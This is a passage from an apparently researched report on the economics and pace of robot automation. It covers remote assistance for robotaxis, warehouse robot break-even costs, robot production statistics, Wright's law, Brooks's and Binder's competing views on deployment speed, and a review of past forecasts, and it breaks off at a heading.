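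The robot in the earlier example stows 224 items an hour. If it needs two minutes of help with 5% of them, it takes up about 22 minutes of a person's time each hour, so one person can look after two or three robots. At 1%, the limit is about 13 robots. In practice, one person could handle fewer, because problems don't arrive at even intervals.

Self-driving cars need much less help. Waymo (2026) disclosed in February that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to an agent, who answers without steering the car. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, which the car can reject. About half the agents work in the Philippines, but the team that handles collisions and other emergencies is in the United States.

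Waymo published the figure after Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving companies about their remote helpers. All seven replied, including Aurora (2026), but none would say how often people step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office. Waymo called that information a trade secret.

Waymo's staffing figure limits how much remote help its cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. At $25 an hour, that is about 74 cents a ride. If a typical session took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could help once every 2.8 miles. The real rate is probably much lower, because agents need spare time for busy periods and some cases take far longer. But we can't conclude from the staffing figure alone that Waymo needs less help than Cruise did. Cruise's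 cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024).

Companies also differ in what they let helpers do. Tesla told Markey that its operators can take direct control as a last resort and drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

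Ratios of cars to remote agents leave out most of the staff. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a fleet manager who watches for problems across many cars, a remote operator who helps one car at a time, and a field operator who goes to the car when remote help fails. Fleets also need cleaners, mechanics and people to charge the cars. If a passenger leaves a door open, someone can have to go to the car just to close it. According to 虎嗅网, Tesla's Cybercab has doors that staff can close remotely for this reason.

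Remote operators of home and factory robots often do the task themselves. While someone steers a humanoid through a chore, the robot saves no labor, and because robots are usually slower than people, the chore may take more paid time than it would by hand. Remote operation can still make sense if the operator earns much less than a local worker, or if the recording is valuable as training data. The laundry robot that used Physical Intelligence's model was under human control 8% of the time, so one operator could cover at most 12 such robots, and only if no two ever needed help at once.

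### Is human backup temporary?

Nieves rejects the idea that people are a temporary support that robots will outgrow. He argues that the most reliable deployments are designed around human help. His company has a stake in the question, and he offers no data, but simple arithmetic supports part of his argument:

helpers on duty = tasks per hour × share needing help × hours per intervention

If a robot fleet handles ten times as many tasks and the share needing human help falls to a tenth of what it was, the fleet still needs the same number of helpers.

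Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, went from one remote assistant per 20 cars to one per 30, 虎嗅网 reports. Its fleet grew faster than that, so it still needs about twice as many assistants. In November 2025 it had just over 900 cars, which would have needed 45 assistants at the old ratio if all were on the road. By the end of September 2026 it had 2,768, according to 钛媒体's *小马智行三季报* (2026), and those would need 92 at the new ratio.

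Waymo may face the same problem. It plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To support that fleet with 70 agents, it would have to cut the work each car creates for them by 85% from the February level. If that work instead fell tenfold in four years, as Waymo's disengagements did from 2015 to 2019, it would need about 160 agents.

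The human work per car seems to be falling. Waymo told Markey that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. Motional, another self-driving company, said unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 but only 6% by 2026. Motional didn't give totals. If other kinds of session stayed as common as before, the total fell by nearly 90%, but they may have become more frequent.

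Expansion, however, tends to increase the need for human help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep running into situations they aren't prepared to handle as the company enters more cities. A low rate of requests for help in Phoenix may not carry over to a city with different roads and weather.

Companies also have to staff for surges in requests for help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that a car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2018. At that rate, an operator who was never idle could cover nearly 4,800 moving cars, more than 100 times as many as each Waymo agent covers now. But an emergency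 that stopped cars over a large area could produce 147,000 requests at once. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its helpers are overloaded, so a shortage of helpers can reduce the number of rides.

Most of the saving came from removing the driver, so it matters less for cost whether remote assistants ever disappear completely. With one assistant for every 20 cars, each car takes up 5% of a person's time. With one for every 30, it takes up 3.3%, so eliminating the assistants would save only that much.

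Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon's robotics division, insisted that a warehouse with 1,000 workers could still have 1,000 or more as robots take on more of the work. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) reports his argument that robots let a site process more orders, which bring more unusual cases that need people, as well as jobs maintaining the machines.

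That could happen, but it would take many more orders. In the stowing example, a person spends 15 seconds on each item when stowing by hand. When robots do the stowing and need help with 5% of items, human work averages six seconds per item, so the site would have to stow about two and a half times as many items to keep everyone busy. If robots needed help with only 1%, it would have to stow 12 times as many. Maintenance jobs would reduce these figures somewhat.

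Other evidence points to fewer workers per site. The New York Times obtained internal Amazon plans to automate about 75% of operations, which could let the company avoid about 600,000 future hires. Amazon said the plans reflected one team's view. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that Amazon's facilities had fewer employees on average than at any time in 16 years, although this was partly because the company had opened more small delivery sites.

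### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of integration, which is the work of installing the robot and connecting it to the site's equipment and software. Suppose integration costs $1 million, spread over five years. At a warehouse that handles 50 million items a year, this adds 0.4 cents per item and lowers the break-even point from 7% to 6.5%. At one that handles five million, it adds 4 cents and lowers the break-even point to 2.2%. If interventions fall by 14% a year, the smaller site will need nearly eight years to get from 7% to 2.2%. Nieves also warns that automating picking without automating packing can cause items to pile up at the packing stage.

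If the robot stands idle during each two-minute intervention, the lost time adds 33 cents to the worker's 83 cents, and the break-even point falls from 7% to 5%. Amazon's measured throughput may already include some of this waiting.

Breakdowns add to the lost time. A robot that runs for 50 hours between failures and takes five hours to repair is available 91% of the time. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures would raise that to 95%. The warehouse may also need spare workers or robots to cover during repairs. Nieves advises buyers to ask for uptime records from a full peak season, because the figures on a specification sheet may not reflect conditions on a busy floor.

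A machine can also be idle because there is no work for it. Epoch AI estimates that Boston Dynamics' Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000. At $400,000 over five years, it costs $80,000 a year before maintenance. If it unloads boxes about twice as fast as a $25-an-hour worker, it does $50 worth of work an hour and has to unload for 1,600 hours a year to cover its price. That is more than six hours every weekday, and a warehouse that gets only a few trailers a day may not have that much work.

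Robotaxis have a similar problem with empty driving. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If driving a mile costs 50 cents, Waymo spends nearly a dollar for every mile with a passenger.

The costs of liability and certification are harder to estimate in advance. When a car has no driver, responsibility for a crash shifts toward the company that runs it. Experience can lower the cost of this liability, and Pony.ai paid 19% less per car when it renewed the insurance on its newest model. But human backup can create new risks. Markey's office reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Certification can delay income as well as add costs. In September 2026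 Tesla had not yet finished showing that the Cybercab met federal safety standards without a steering wheel, and this limited how many it could put into service.

### Pony.ai's working cars and continuing losses

A robot can work well and still lose money for its developer. Pony.ai reported in its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that its newest robotaxis were breaking even in Guangzhou. Each averaged 23 trips a day and brought in 299 yuan (about $42) a day after discounts and refunds. The operating costs Pony.ai listed included charging, remote assistance, ground support, maintenance, insurance, parking and hardware depreciation.

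Yet Pony.ai as a whole lost $61.6 million that quarter on revenue of $25.4 million. In 2025, its robotaxis brought in 116 million yuan, while the company had an adjusted loss of 1.2 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). The loss also covers its self-driving trucks and the development of future vehicles, so it does not measure the robotaxi service alone.

The cars can pay for this development only if each earns more than it costs to run. If each made a profit of 50 yuan a day, Pony.ai would need about 66,000 cars to cover a yearly loss of 1.2 billion yuan, 24 times as many as it had in September 2026.

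The gap has begun to narrow. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 75% from a year earlier, operating expenses rose only 3%, and the adjusted loss shrank 14% to 328 million yuan. Some of the robotaxi revenue came from selling cars to partners, who then pay the costs of owning them. Those partners may find a car worth buying if it covers its own costs, even while its developer is still losing money.

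## How fast robots are built, bought and installed

After a robot proves profitable at one site, it takes time to install it at thousands of others. Industrial arms are the best guide to how long, because factories have used them profitably for decades and sales are still growing.

### Five million industrial robots

Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In 2015 they installed about 249,000, judging by the regional totals in IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Installations therefore grew by about 9% a year over the decade, but unevenly. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) gives 542,000 for 2024, hardly more than in 2021.

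China accounted for all of the growth in robot installations in 2025. It installed 354,000 robots, nearly 60,000 more than the year before, and the world total rose by about the same number. Factories elsewhere installed roughly 247,000 each year. Installations rose in the United States and India but fell in Japan and Germany.

China now buys 59% of the world's new industrial robots. The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries installed 72% of them, based on figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers made 55% of the robots installed in the country, down from 57% in 2024.

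The figure of five million working robots is an estimate. For most countries, IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average working life was closer to 15 years, but some of today's cheap robots may last less than five. If all robots lasted only five years, there would be about 2.7 million working robots. IFR also lets suppliers report shipments instead of installations, so a robot in storage can count as installed.

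Under the 12-year rule, the stock keeps growing for years after sales level off. If factories kept buying 600,000 robots a year, the calculated stock would still rise from 5 million to 7.2 million, because the robots leaving the total come from years when sales were much lower. Yearly installations are therefore a better sign of whether demand is growing. IFR expects them to grow by about 7.6% a year, to 806,000 in 2029.

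Factories could use many more robots without any technical advance. There are 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). For the world to match South Korea, the stock of robots would have to grow sevenfold, which would take about 23 years at 9% a year. Some countries may never reach that level, because their factories make goods that are harder to automate than cars or electronics. These averages also don't show how many factories have no robots.

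### Service robots and humanoids

Makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to IFR's release on service robots. Transport and logistics robots made up nearly half. Hospitality robots, mostly machines that guide visitors or give information, ranked second, and cleaning robots third. In the United States, most customers now rent these robots as a service, which spares them a large upfront payment.

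These figures are less complete than those for industrial robots because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. IFR strongly discourages comparing one edition with another, so the figures can't be used to calculate a ten-year growth rate. The two sets of statistics also overlap somewhat, because when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile base, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot.

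Humanoid production is growing much faster from a much smaller base. The head of a Chinese industry body gave the highest estimate for the first half of 2026, saying that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids, or 97% of the world total (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). IDC counted far fewer worldwide and put China's share at about 78% (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026).

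Counts of humanoids may disagree partly because they define the term differently. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, not counting its wheeled models, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Other counts may include wheeled models.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with shipments of humanoid robots. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. If the highest count is right, Chinese makers had shipped four fifths of the 50,000 by the end of June.

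Raising production from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million means multiplying it by a thousand, or doubling it ten times. The time this takes depends enormously on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Where that rate comes from | Years from 10,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Industrial robots, 2015 to 2025 | 80 |
| 24% | Professional service robots, 2025 | 32 |
| 100% | Hypothetical yearly doubling | 10 |
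| 432% | Humanoids, first half of 2026 (IDC) | 4 |

The last row is a poor forecast, because later doublings are much harder than early ones. The first doubling adds 10,000 robots a year, which one large factory can build, while the tenth adds five million, more than eight times as many as all the industrial robots installed in 2025. Demand would also have to keep up, and much of the recent growth came from parks, shops and other public venues, which need a limited number of robots to greet visitors.

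AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance were "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### Wright's law

Robots could also spread faster because making more of them makes each one cheaper. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of airplane production in which labor costs fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, or the experience curve. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) both give versions of the formula:

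unit cost = cost of the first unit × (total units produced)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The exponent b reflects how strongly costs respond to experience, and the learning rate is the percentage by which they fall each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. An exponent of 0.32 gives Wright's 20%. A new product can double its total several times in a year, while an old one takes many years.

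Suppose makers have built 10,000 humanoids of some type and the latest costs $30,000 to make. After ten more doublings they will have built about ten million, and the cost depends heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $18,000 |
| 10% | $10,500 |
| 20% | $3,200 |
| 29% | $940 |

The top rate corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, which the economist William Nordhaus considered the upper end of the realistic range, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). The 5% rate also comes from Wright, who found that raw material costs fell much more slowly than labor costs.

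Applying Wright's 20% to a whole robot is therefore too optimistic. If $20,000 of the $30,000 is labor and $10,000 is materials, and each falls at the rate Wright found for it, the robot costs about $8,100 after ten doublings. Materials then make up nearly three quarters of the cost, so further savings come slowly. Many of a humanoid's parts, such as batteries and electronics, are also already mass-produced for other products, so ten million humanoids would add relatively little to the world's experience of making batteries.

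Humanoids are too new for anyone to estimate their learning rate reliably. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that the learning curve applies only once a technology is on the market, and that costs may even rise before then. Prices are an imperfect substitute for costs, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers. Unitree, which sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500, does not seem to be doing so, since its profit in the first nine months of 2026 was 21% of revenue.

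It is also hard to tell whether production causes the savings. If total output doubles every year and costs fall by 20% a year, the data fit Wright's law perfectly, but they would look the same if research alone had lowered costs at that pace. The difference matters to a government considering buying robots in bulk to make them cheaper, because that policy works only if production itself brings costs down.

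Industrial robot makers now gain production experience slowly. The number of robots in use has slightly more than doubled in seven years. If the total number ever built had also doubled, a 20% learning rate (a 20% fall in costs with each doubling of that total) would have reduced costs by only about 3% a year. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the total includes retired robots and so grew by a smaller percentage. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000.

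Cheaper robots won't help much where reliability is the problem. In the earlier stowing example, a robot that needed help with 20% of items would cost more than the worker even if the machine were free.

### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks thinks people constantly underestimate how long all this takes. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that bad predictions often come from confusing four processes that run at very different speeds:

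- **Research ideas** take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, but neural networks did not take over image recognition until 2012. Once an idea works, major refinements may arrive every six months.
- **Hype** can build within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and soon afterward nearly every AI advertisement on them was about agents.
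- **Deployment at scale** usually takes 20 years or more for software, although copying it costs nothing. Linux, a free version of the Unix operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer still.
- **Reshaping the economy** takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale. Brooks's examples include sailing ships, electricity in homes, air travel and shipping containers.

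By this reasoning, a rapid series of better robot models is little indication of how soon robots will be common. Companies also have to build supply chains and support their customers, and Brooks thinks people wrongly assume that this will just happen. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives another example from his own research, a paper he presented in 1985 on how a robot could build a map by recognizing places it had already visited. The method took about 30 years to start becoming practical, partly thanks to cheap computer chips.

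Brooks's examples are better evidence for the order of the stages than for how long each one takes. He says that deployment begins with a "really solidly engineered product", but he starts the history of self-driving cars with Dickmanns's 1987 van, a research vehicle. If deployment instead began in 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public, it has lasted only about six years, and most of the time since 1987 was spent developing a product that worked. This supports his warning about demonstrations, but it does not show that a finished product must take decades to spread.

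The 50-year claim is harder to test because Brooks doesn't say how to tell when a technology has reshaped an economy. He also chose the examples himself, and a different list might give a different figure.

### How long technologies take to arrive

Economists have tried to measure such delays more systematically. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, on average. A later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries, including newer technologies from computing and sustainable energy.

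These averages measure something different from Brooks's 50 years, though the numbers are close. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) distinguishes the time a technology takes to arrive in a country from how intensively people there eventually use it. The averages cover only the time to arrival, which comes well before a technology reshapes the economy. But they start at invention, while Brooks's 50 years start only after deployment at scale has begun. They also include many poor countries that adopted technologies late, so they overstate the delay in the countries that adopt first.

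Both studies found that lags have become shorter. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito, found that the gaps between countries in how much they use a typical technology have closed by about 4% a year. The gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that the 50-year lag might now have shrunk to ten years. Brooks dismissed this as the "this time is different" mistake. The studies support the reader's view that lags have shortened, but they don't show a fall to ten years. Part of the decline may also be a statistical illusion. A technology invented 30 years ago can't yet have a recorded lag of 50 years, so its slowest adopters may be missing from the data. Brooks also points out that machines usually take longer to spread than software.

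### Robots that build robots

Some researchers think such history will be a poor guide if robots become able to do the work of making more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, begins with an AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that can do every remote job can also control a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction.
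2. The bodies are affordable. A humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, so it should cost tens of thousands of dollars at similar volumes.
3. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be available to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, since factories can make robots but can't make people.
4. An automated economy could therefore put most of its output into more factories, power plants and robots, which would in turn produce more.

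Binder estimated the speed from 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Binder found that physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it were reinvested. With construction time included, doubling would still take well under two years.

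These rates apply to an economy that is already automated, and getting there would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labor that costs $30 an hour. This assumes the robot is as fast as a person and never stops for repairs or charging. If it worked 20 hours a day at a third of a person's speed, it would still pay for itself in about five months, not counting the cost of any human help. A robot's ability to work unaided therefore matters far more than whether it costs $20,000 or $40,000.

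Binder accepts that AI would take time to spread, but treats this as a delay of a few years. A few tasks that only people can do would not stop growth right away either. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. If people had to do one task in five, the limit would be fivefold. In both cases, the freed workers would need to have the right skills and live in the right places.

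In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought consider even faster growth, in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might impose. The first phase does not depend on capable robots, so physical production could speed up before robots can replace most workers.

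Some past cases suggest that robot production could expand quickly. During the Second World War, American car makers switched to building aircraft and tanks within a few years. Military planners later used tables like Binder's to study how quickly industry could be mobilized again. China's recent growth in humanoid production also shows that manufacturers can expand quickly when they expect demand. But the wartime manufacturers had a government that wanted as many of their weapons as it could get, and those weapons already worked, while most robot makers still have to persuade customers that their machines are worth buying.

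The two sides disagree mainly about who will do the work of deployment. Brooks expects deployment to take decades, largely because people need time to build supply chains, adapt workplaces and support customers. In Binder's scenario, AI and robots do most of that work themselves, and their numbers grow as they do it. Current robots are far from this. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, for example, still needs a worker to drive it to the trailer. Binder says today's AI is not close to AGI, so the forecast of yearly doubling applies only after a large advance that has not happened.

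If that advance comes, past adoption lags will be weak evidence of how fast robots will spread, because people had to build, install and maintain all earlier machines. Without it, Binder's calculation gives no reason to expect robots to spread faster than other machines have. Even with AGI, customers may prefer to wait and governments may refuse permits. Binder expects regulation to slow deployment, but thinks some country would allow it because the profits would be so large.

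## What each pattern implies for when work is automated

Binder's forecast depends on AI that can do any cognitive work. Without such AI, robots could still take over physical work, but the projected dates differ by more than a decade depending on whether robots improve through small steps, a breakthrough or some of both.

### Three cases

In the incremental case, each task has its own failure rate, which falls by a fairly steady percentage a year, and success at one task does little to speed up work on the next. Robots take over tasks one by one, starting in the most controlled settings, because engineers can arrange those sites to suit the robot and fewer rare situations come up. Unloading boxes comes early, picking mixed goods later, and work in family homes or on building sites last. The harm a mistake can do also affects the order, since dropping a parcel matters much less than dropping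 a person the robot is helping out of bed. The clearest sign of this case would be a robot's second job taking about as long to automate as its first.

In the breakthrough case, one model makes robots reliable enough at many tasks at about the same time, even in unfamiliar places. Demand for robots then exceeds supply, so the pace of automation depends on how fast companies can build and install them. Waiting lists would grow, and robots would start regular work in unrelated jobs, such as packing orders and cleaning hotel rooms, within a year or two of each other.

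In the mixed case, a general model makes it easy to start a robot on a new task, but making the robot reliable still takes years. Pilots would multiply much faster than production deployments, and companies would keep hiring remote helpers. This could easily look to outsiders like a breakthrough, because robots would keep appearing in new jobs.

### A warehouse job and a household job

Stowing goods in Amazon's warehouses and tidying a living room show how much the cases differ. The calculations use these assumptions:

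- **Rate of improvement.** Without a breakthrough, failures fall by 14% a year, the rough rate from the picking contests, or by 24%, which Duane's growth law gives if the exponent is 0.4 and total experience doubles every year.
- **Breakthrough.** A new model arrives in 2028 and cuts failures tenfold within a year. The date is only an illustration.
- **Stowing.** Amazon's Stow robot had a 4.8% defect rate in early 2025 and has to reach 0.5%. Amazon's operations workers in the US earn nearly $24 an hour on average, according to Madan (2026), in *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour*. If each defect takes a worker two minutes, the improvement cuts the cost of dealing with defects from 3.8 cents per item to 0.4 cents. Installing enough robots for 80% of the work then takes five years.
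- **Tidying.** Figure's robots failed in 60% of their living-room trials in September 2026. A family will accept a 5% failure rate.
- **Number of chores.** A $20,000 home robot that lasts five years costs $11 a day. If its owner values an hour of free time at $20, it has to save 33 minutes of housework a day. Tidying saves ten minutes, so the robot needs about four such chores to be worth buying. In the incremental case, each further chore meets the standard two years after the last.

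| Case | Stowing meets the standard | Robots do 80% of stowing | Tidying meets the standard | Robot can do four chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 2033–2040 | 2038–2045 | 2036–2043 | 2042–2049 |
| Mixed | 2033–2040 | 2038–2045 | 2036–2043 | 2036–2043 |
| Breakthrough | 2029 | 2034 | 2029 | 2029 |

The mixed case doesn't change when stowing is automated, because Amazon has already done the initial work. It brings the home robot forward by six years, because a family needs one robot to do several chores and a general model lets developers work on all of them at once.

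In the breakthrough case, most families would have to wait for a robot. Makers are on course to ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production doubled every year and every robot went to an American home, robots would not reach a tenth of the country's roughly 130 million households until early 2034. Warehouse stowing needs only about 6,800 robots, so refitting the warehouses would probably take longer than building the machines.

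The dates are much less certain than the differences between the cases. The 14% rate comes from comparing robots that did different jobs, and common failures in homes may be quicker to fix than rare ones in warehouses. If failures in tidying halved every 20 months, the pace METR estimated for Tesla's driver-assistance system, the robot would meet the standard in late 2032. Remote helpers could also allow earlier sales in all three cases, if families don't mind a stranger seeing inside their homes.

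### Could AI engineers speed up the incremental case?

If small improvements depend on engineers' time, AI that does engineering could make them come faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the AI research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. They are also expensive, with top researchers using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

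Robot engineers do plenty of similar work, such as writing control software, searching failure logs and training networks. But they also have to build grippers, replace worn parts and test changes on real machines. The benefit of AI labor depends on how their time divides between the two:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share of time spent on physical work + share spent on engineering that AI can't do)

| Share of time that is engineering | AI does 46% of the engineering | AI does 90% of the engineering |
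|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 times faster | 2.2 times faster |
| 20% | 1.1 times faster | 1.2 times faster |

The calculation favors AI, because it assumes the agents work instantly and nobody has to check the results. OpenAI's 46% also covers only tasks of a certain length, not all of a researcher's work.

At the slower rate of improvement, Stow meets its standard in 2040. A 2.2-fold speedup starting now would bring that forward to 2033, and a 1.2-fold speedup only to about 2038.

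OpenAI's figures can't show which of these is closer for robots, but the time that robot tests take is better evidence. Amazon tested Stow's new ranking model on 922 pods, which takes only about a day of running time at about eight items per pod and just over 300 items an hour. Building the model must have taken much longer, so the engineers' time was probably the main limit, and AI labor could have helped a good deal.

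Tests of reliability take longer, especially in homes. Suppose engineers want to confirm that a change has cut Stow's defect rate from 0.5% to 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, they need about 140,000 attempts, half of them without the change. A hundred stations could do that in less than five hours. Confirming that a tidying robot's failure rate has fallen from 5% to 4% takes only about 13,500 attempts, but a hundred homes tidied once a day would take four and a half months to provide them. Engineers could mess up the same laboratory room repeatedly, but that would reveal little about how the robot performs in unfamiliar homes.

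AI labor should therefore speed up robots in large warehouses more than robots in homes, which would widen the gap between them in the incremental case. AI labor helps even less where the failures that matter are very rare, as with serious car crashes, because it still takes millions of miles of driving to confirm that the cars have become safer. Simulation can replace some of this testing, but it is unreliable for manipulation.

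### Brooks's predictions since 2018

Past forecasts give some idea of how much to trust any of these dates. On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they "held up pretty well", but that he was a little too optimistic overall.

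Brooks's format makes a good score easier to get, because most of his robotics predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year and so fail only if robots arrive early. For example, he predicted that robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He gave the same date for robots that carry packages from a vehicle into a house. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he scored both as correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He was very probably right that both would take at least ten years, but his score would be the same if they took 40.

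His biggest error about capability was to predict, too pessimistically, that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do. That is a defensible reading of what he wrote in 2018, but the cars carry passengers without a driver, which is what matters to taxi drivers.

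Brooks has done better on how quickly robots spread. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He later agreed to count services with remote helpers, which made the prediction easier to disprove. Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026, so it would have to expand nearly fourfold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Some of his newer judgments already look doubtful. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered to the future of self-driving cars in the US, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". He also thought Tesla's car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. By December that car was running in Austin and Dallas, though Tesla has not shown that its service is as safe as Waymo's.

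He predicts that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This will be hard to score because he does not say how good a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong. He is more precise about household robots, predicting that one able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would arrive no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and no earlier than 2035 at a price most people could afford. He now says both dates are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated such a robot even in a lab. Figure later ran trials in 30 rented homes, but they tested three chores, not whether the robot could get around a whole house.

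### What companies promised

Executives have been far too optimistic about self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions they had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late. Brooks chose the list and uses a strict definition of self-driving, so another judge might count a few as correct. Most of the errors were probably about capability, because the companies had no car that could drive itself well enough to sell.

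Tesla's recent promises failed for both reasons. In October 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he reduced this to doubling the fleet, which had started with about 30 cars. This delay was mainly due to capability, since Musk was waiting for better software. He had also wanted the service to reach six more cities that year, including Miami and San Francisco, but Brooks found it in none of them and thought Tesla could not get the permits. Tesla passed 500 vehicles across all its cities less than a year after the deadline Musk had set for Austin.

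Waymo has a better record of keeping its promises. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then promised five more cities for 2026, for a planned total of ten, and had 13 operating areas by November. Both times, Waymo was forecasting the spread of cars that already worked. But the freeway ban shows that a failure of capability can still reverse an expansion.

Production limits alone would keep makers from meeting the boldest promises about humanoids. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, makers would have built only about 1.6 million by the end of 2030, for all kinds of work worldwide.

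Others in the industry have been more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Dogrusoz thought the idea was right but the technology was not ready. Weave's own robot has since folded laundry commercially, with some human help.

### Amazon's plan to hire fewer people

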